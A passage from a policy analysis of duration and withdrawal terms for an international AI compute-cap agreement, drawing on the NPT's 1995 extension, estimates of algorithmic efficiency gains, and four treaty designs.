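The clause probably would not work against the countries that matter most. A government that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to dismantle its computing industry as it withdraws, and the draft does not say whether its withdrawal would still be valid if it refused. The United States and China would also sit on the council that supervised the handover, and neither could easily threaten the other with military strikes. The paper concedes that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice.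 It mentions stronger devices, such as switches that would let the two countries permanently shut off each other's chips, or hardware that needs regular approval from several countries to keep running. These would make the threat more believable, but governments would have to trust the devices before joining.

Under his sovereignty criterion, Finke also argues that a government that has changed its mind is more likely to cheat if leaving is too hard. Yet he would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, an odd example because Japan ended that treaty simply by giving notice.

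Even without the clause, states might still be able to withdraw. The Vienna Convention lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances in narrow cases, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up would be a likely case. But the rule applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had read his paper would have foreseen this one.

### What Finke leaves out about the NPT

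Finke's appendix on earlier treaties gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months instead of three. This makes the four months he recommends look shorter than the NPT's period, when it is a month longer. The mistake does not affect his recommendation, because he derives it from construction times.

He also leaves out the 1995 package. He describes a fixed time limit as a term that ends with a conference where the members vote on an extension. This is close to Article X.2, and he grades its precedent high, although the NPT's members used their conference to make the treaty permanent. A five-year AI agreement would reach the same kind of conference much sooner, and governments would probably ask for political promises there too. In his proposal, the parties bargain only over relaxation conditions and a two-year extension. He does not consider what else they might demand in return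 for their consent, or what would happen if the others agreed to those demands and then broke their promises.

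## Choosing duration terms for an AI agreement

Under the NPT, non-nuclear states gave up weapons when they joined and then waited for the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. An AI agreement could easily follow the same order. States without frontier AI would accept inspections of their computing chips and a cap on training from the start. The leading states, currently the United States and China, would promise things that take longer to deliver, such as access to AI services, help with safety, or restraint in what they build themselves. Scher and colleagues expect benefits of this kind, including security and access to AI infrastructure, to attract reluctant governments.

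In Scher and colleagues' draft, the leading states would obey the same cap as everyone else, so the exchange is less one-sided than the NPT's. But the cap covers only new training and leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times what they would allow. A company that had already trained a model above the cap could keep it, while nobody could lawfully train a rival. The agreement's starting date would then divide states much as the NPT's cut-off of 1 January 1967 did, though this comparison is an inference that Scher and colleagues do not make.

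If the promised benefits never arrive, a non-frontier state's options depend largely on the duration clause. That clause is harder to write than the NPT's because a fixed cap on computing power becomes less restrictive over time, and because parties can gain from preparing for the agreement to end.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

The cap in both drafts would permit better models each year as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C permits abilities that would have taken C × gᵗ at the start.

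Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, but published estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware, although prices reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. One of those four estimates includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, and it is barely 1.1-fold.

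Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes post-training, the later stage of training that most estimates largely miss. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, gives 16 to 60 for models that match an ability earlier models already had.

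The table applies these rates to a cap of 10²⁴ operations:

| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Cap's equivalent after three years | After five years | Time for the cap to double in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Tadepalli, scale-independent gains only | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Over seven years |
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 12 months |
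| 2.5× | Tadepalli, pooled | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 9 months |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 months |
| 6× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁹ | 3.6 months |
| 16× | MIRI, low end | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10³⁰ | 3 months |

The lowest rate matters because a cap might itself slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the past decade's gain to two changes in how developers design and size their models, and Epoch AI notes that both help more in larger training runs. In tiny runs of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. If future gains also depend on larger runs, a cap would remove some of them. But 10²⁴ operations is a large run by this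 standard. Epoch AI estimates from the same results a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ operations, but warns that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸.

The highest rates probably overstate what would happen under a cap. Small models catch up partly by training on the output of larger ones, and if nobody could train larger models, small ones could catch up only with those that already existed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures how much more capable models became each year on a fixed training budget, which is closer to the effect of a cap. Its estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its own scale, with a median of about 0.4. Planning for a twofold to tenfold gain each year seems reasonable, but after five years the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 3,000.

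The NPT's drafters did not have this problem, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and hardly changed during the treaty's first 25 years. A threefold annual gain compounds to a factor of about 850 billion over 25 years. No trend would last that long, but a fixed cap on computing power would lose most of its effect long before a 25-year term ended.

The lower limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues would weaken at the same rate. Training runs below 10²² operations would need no approval. With threefold gains each year, a run at that limit would after about 4.2 years match what a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations could do at the start. The draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues say the size of cluster inspectors must watch would also shrink threefold a year, so a threshold of 16 chips would fall to 0.6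 of a chip after three years. Inspectors might then have to monitor consumer computers, and it is unclear whether anyone could. This is a main reason Scher and colleagues want to ban the research behind these gains.

How often the parties need to adjust the cap depends on how much loosening they will accept. If the cap loosens in effect by a factor of g each year, and they will accept a factor of F between adjustments, the longest interval is ln F ÷ ln g years. If the cap loosens threefold a year and they will let it no more than double, they need to adjust it every seven or eight months. The annual meeting Miotti proposes would let it triple, and a conference every three or five years would be far too rare.

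This suggests splitting work that the NPT's review conferences combine. A small technical body could adjust the thresholds every six to twelve months, and governments could meet every two or three years to judge whether members were keeping their promises. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes an expert panel that meets regularly to revise the thresholds. The panel would lower them when a model reached a given level of performance with less computing power than the previous best, and would keep a large safety margin because tests of AI are imprecise.

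### Preparing for the end

American officials warned in 1967 that a known end date would lead NPT members to do as much lawful preparation as they could. Finke makes a similar point about AI developers who expect a cap to lapse. The argument applies to chips, data centres and unreleased research, but each raises a different problem.

Chips resemble the plutonium that NPT members could stockpile under inspection. A company could buy them to run existing models, then use them for training when the cap ended. Scher and colleagues concede that if chips exist, other governments might have too little time to stop a state that decided to build a forbidden system. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might extend that time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep chips so that people could go on using current AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose hardware that limits how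 chips connect to each other, which would make a sudden switch to training harder.

Data centres take longer to build, but the fastest so far took about four months, and Finke gives twelve months as the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site. Under a five-year term, a government could wait until the final year to start building and still have a data centre ready on the day the limits ended.

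Unreleased research would be the hardest to control, because inspectors would have little to count. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. A company that kept three advances of that size secret until the cap ended would gain a factor of about 370, equal to more than five years of progress at threefold a year. A last-minute extension would stop the company from using new chips for large training runs, but it would still have the research. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work.

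The time needed to break out of an agreement also shrinks while it is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rivals that pause frontier AI and monitor each other. As their computing power grows, a secret project takes less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Shared, verified safety research extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These results depend on the example's assumptions, but all three periods are shorter than the five years Finke recommends.

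Suppose that when the agreement began, a state would need twelve months to train a forbidden model using all its chips. If its chip stock doubled and its training efficiency tripled each year, the same training run would take two months a year later and ten days a year after that. A four-month notice period would then give the other members no time to respond before the model was ready.

Preparing for the end of an AI agreement may also cost less than preparing for the end of the NPT. With the made-up values used for a rolling NPT, a leading state should concede once the chance of a lapse passes 3 per cent, and a second state, which must spend 2 units to prepare, should start preparing at 10 per cent. But if the second state can earn back 1.5 units by renting out its chips, preparing costs it only 0.5 units, so it should start at 2.5 per cent, before the leading state has reason to concede.

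### Four designs

The four main options differ in who gains from delay and what happens when the parties cannot agree:

| Design | Who has leverage once the agreement is in force | If the parties fail to agree | As a deadline nears | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | The leading states | All duties continue, and a fixed cap loosens | No deadline, but states hedge against sudden withdrawal | Inferred from the NPT after 1995 |
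| Fixed term with a sunset | Whoever would lose least if it lapsed | All limits end | Stockpiling and late bargaining | Finke on developers, otherwise inferred from New START |
| Rolling term | Whoever can assemble a majority to stop renewal | The next period begins | Lobbying for votes, with less stockpiling | Inferred from Bunn's and Indonesia's 1995 proposals |
| Permanent with dated obligations | States waiting for the next promised benefit | The stated consequence takes effect | Requests for delay or looser definitions | Inferred from the test ban and the Montreal Protocol |

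Under a permanent agreement, non-frontier states have the most leverage before they join, but only if the leading states need their cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Washington and Beijing would therefore have little need for other states' cooperation at the start, and much more by the third year. A state that signed a permanent agreement on the first day would give up its leverage before its cooperation mattered much.

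A fixed cap also changes who benefits from deadlock. Deadlock in the NPT leaves every duty as it was, but a permanent cap would weaken whenever one government blocked an adjustment. A more cautious government would therefore have to win every vote to keep the cap from weakening.

*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger puts itself at a disadvantage by accepting terms that make leaving difficult. A state that is catching up in AI would therefore probably resist a permanent agreement, while a state whose lead is shrinking would have reason to want one.

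A sunset clause would probably give non-frontier states less leverage than Article X.2 gave the NPT's members. In 1995 the nuclear-weapon states had much to lose from a lapse, because well over a hundred governments would have been free to seek the bomb. If an AI agreement lapsed, the leading states could start training within weeks, while most others could not. A few non-frontier states, such as those that make chips or chipmaking equipment, would have more influence.

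The best argument for a sunset clause is that it might persuade uncertain governments to sign. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found, in a random sample of agreements, that states use fixed terms more when they are uncertain and averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. The future of AI is certainly uncertain, but a sunset would also be very burdensome. Each expiry would encourage hedging and return the parties to the first of the two stages of cooperation described in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, which are bargaining over which deal to adopt and then enforcing it.

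A rolling term avoids a sudden lapse, since the agreement continues unless a majority stops it. Most governments would expect renewal and prepare less for the agreement's end. If the NPT had adopted a rolling term, the non-nuclear states could have threatened to stop renewal. In an AI agreement, stopping renewal would also free the leading states from their limits, so non-frontier states that feared an AI race would rarely want to vote for it. A leading state that wanted to resume training might lobby small governments for the votes to stop renewal, as Washington lobbied for votes in 1995. One answer would be to let the majority shorten a period or demand changes, but not end the agreement.

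The remaining design makes the basic duties permanent and sets deadlines for the leading states' promises. Each deadline would give non-frontier states a chance to press for one benefit without putting the whole agreement at risk, and nobody could plan for a day when all limits ended. This seems the best of the four for AI. But in 2000 the parties to the NPT set a five-year target for a fissile material treaty, missed it, and suffered no penalty. The design would do little better unless leading states faced consequences for missing a deadline.

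### Devices the 1995 package lacked

Of the disarmament promises in the 1995 package, only the test ban had a calendar date, a responsible body and a clear way to tell whether it had been met, and negotiators finished the text on time. An AI agreement could give every main promise all three. For example, the leading states could promise a stated amount of computing time for other members' safety researchers within twelve months. Dates fit things that governments control, such as money, computing time and access for inspectors. A date for sharing powerful models might force a government to release a dangerous one, and a date for solving a research problem might produce a solution only on paper. The promises should also cover results, because the test ban still has not taken effect some thirty years after its text was finished.

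Automatic consequences would remove the need to agree on a response after each failure. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes something similar for the two leading states in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), arguing that a workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without requiring trust. If a leading state breaks a promise to non-frontier states, the consequence should not be looser safety limits, since this would punish everyone. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval. The approving body could refuse new runs by a leading state until it delivered what it owed.

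The leading states might refuse to join on such terms. Trump already opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, and in 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states rejected anything that tied the treaty's duration to their conduct. Washington and Beijing might accept a penalty that each wanted to hold over the other, and non-frontier states could then ask for the same rule to cover promises made to them. Someone would still have to decide that a state was late. The dispute over the restored sanctions on Iran shows that an automatic procedure can leave each side claiming that the law supports it.

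A default stated in the treaty would have settled the argument over whether the NPT "expired" in 1995. An AI agreement needs one default for the treaty and another for the cap. The treaty could continue if a vote failed, and the cap could fall threefold each year unless the members voted to hold it. Deadlock would then keep the effect of the limits roughly constant, and a government that wanted looser limits would have to persuade others.

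The drawback is that nobody knows the right rate. If efficiency doubled each year, a cap that fell threefold a year would be about 7.6 times stricter after five years than the parties intended. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the cap would still have loosened about 400-fold. A cap that started at 10²⁴ would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, low enough to affect many ordinary research projects. The technical body would need the power to correct the rate based on evidence, and the automatic fall would apply when it could not decide.

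Voting rules could stop one state from blocking a review, as Russia did at the 2022 NPT review conference. The members could fix the agenda and the date of the next meeting in the treaty, publish the chair's factual report even if some members rejected it, and adjust limits by vote, as the Montreal Protocol allows. The protocol's double majority would work badly if there were only two leading states, because a majority of that group would require both, giving each a veto. In a group of five, three votes would be enough.

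A powerful state that lost a vote might leave, and a report it rejected would carry less political weight than one adopted by consensus. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's computing thresholds without full approval by the European Parliament. This shows that quick adjustment is possible, but EU members already accept common courts and a common executive, which the United States and China do not have.

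### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

The NPT's non-nuclear members had leverage in 1995 partly because many of them could eventually have built a bomb. Few states could train a frontier model without American or Chinese help, and the leading states might find it easier to control chip exports than to make promises to other governments. Most governments would then have no leverage over an extension, whatever the agreement's duration terms. The United States and China would bargain mainly with each other, as the United States and Russia did over New START, and bilateral treaties would be a better guide for them than the 1995 extension.

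Private companies own most of the chips, models and unpublished research that an AI agreement would limit. A government that promised other states access to AI would have to pay its own companies to provide it or pass laws requiring them to. Companies would also have a direct interest in the outcome of any renewal vote. Their role may help in one respect, since they already set conditions for releasing a model, and Finke suggests that they turn these into conditions a treaty could use for relaxing its limits.

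What the limits cover could also change. Scher and colleagues note that newer models gain ability by using more computing power when they answer questions, which a cap on training does not limit. Finke thinks an agreement could instead restrict abilities directly, such as an AI system copying itself without human help. Such limits would not loosen each year as a computing cap does, but he says that nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that developers could not get around.

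An AI agreement would be easier to verify than the NPT in some ways and harder in others. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could probably count. But research is much harder to check than nuclear material, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which already had inspectors when the NPT took effect. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the new US–China dialogue and incident channel have no verification or enforcement and are not arms control. If governments signed a cap now, they would have to develop inspection methods while the cap loosened. In Gan's example, cheaper monitoring let cooperation last longer, so work on inspection before signing could matter as much as the length of the term.
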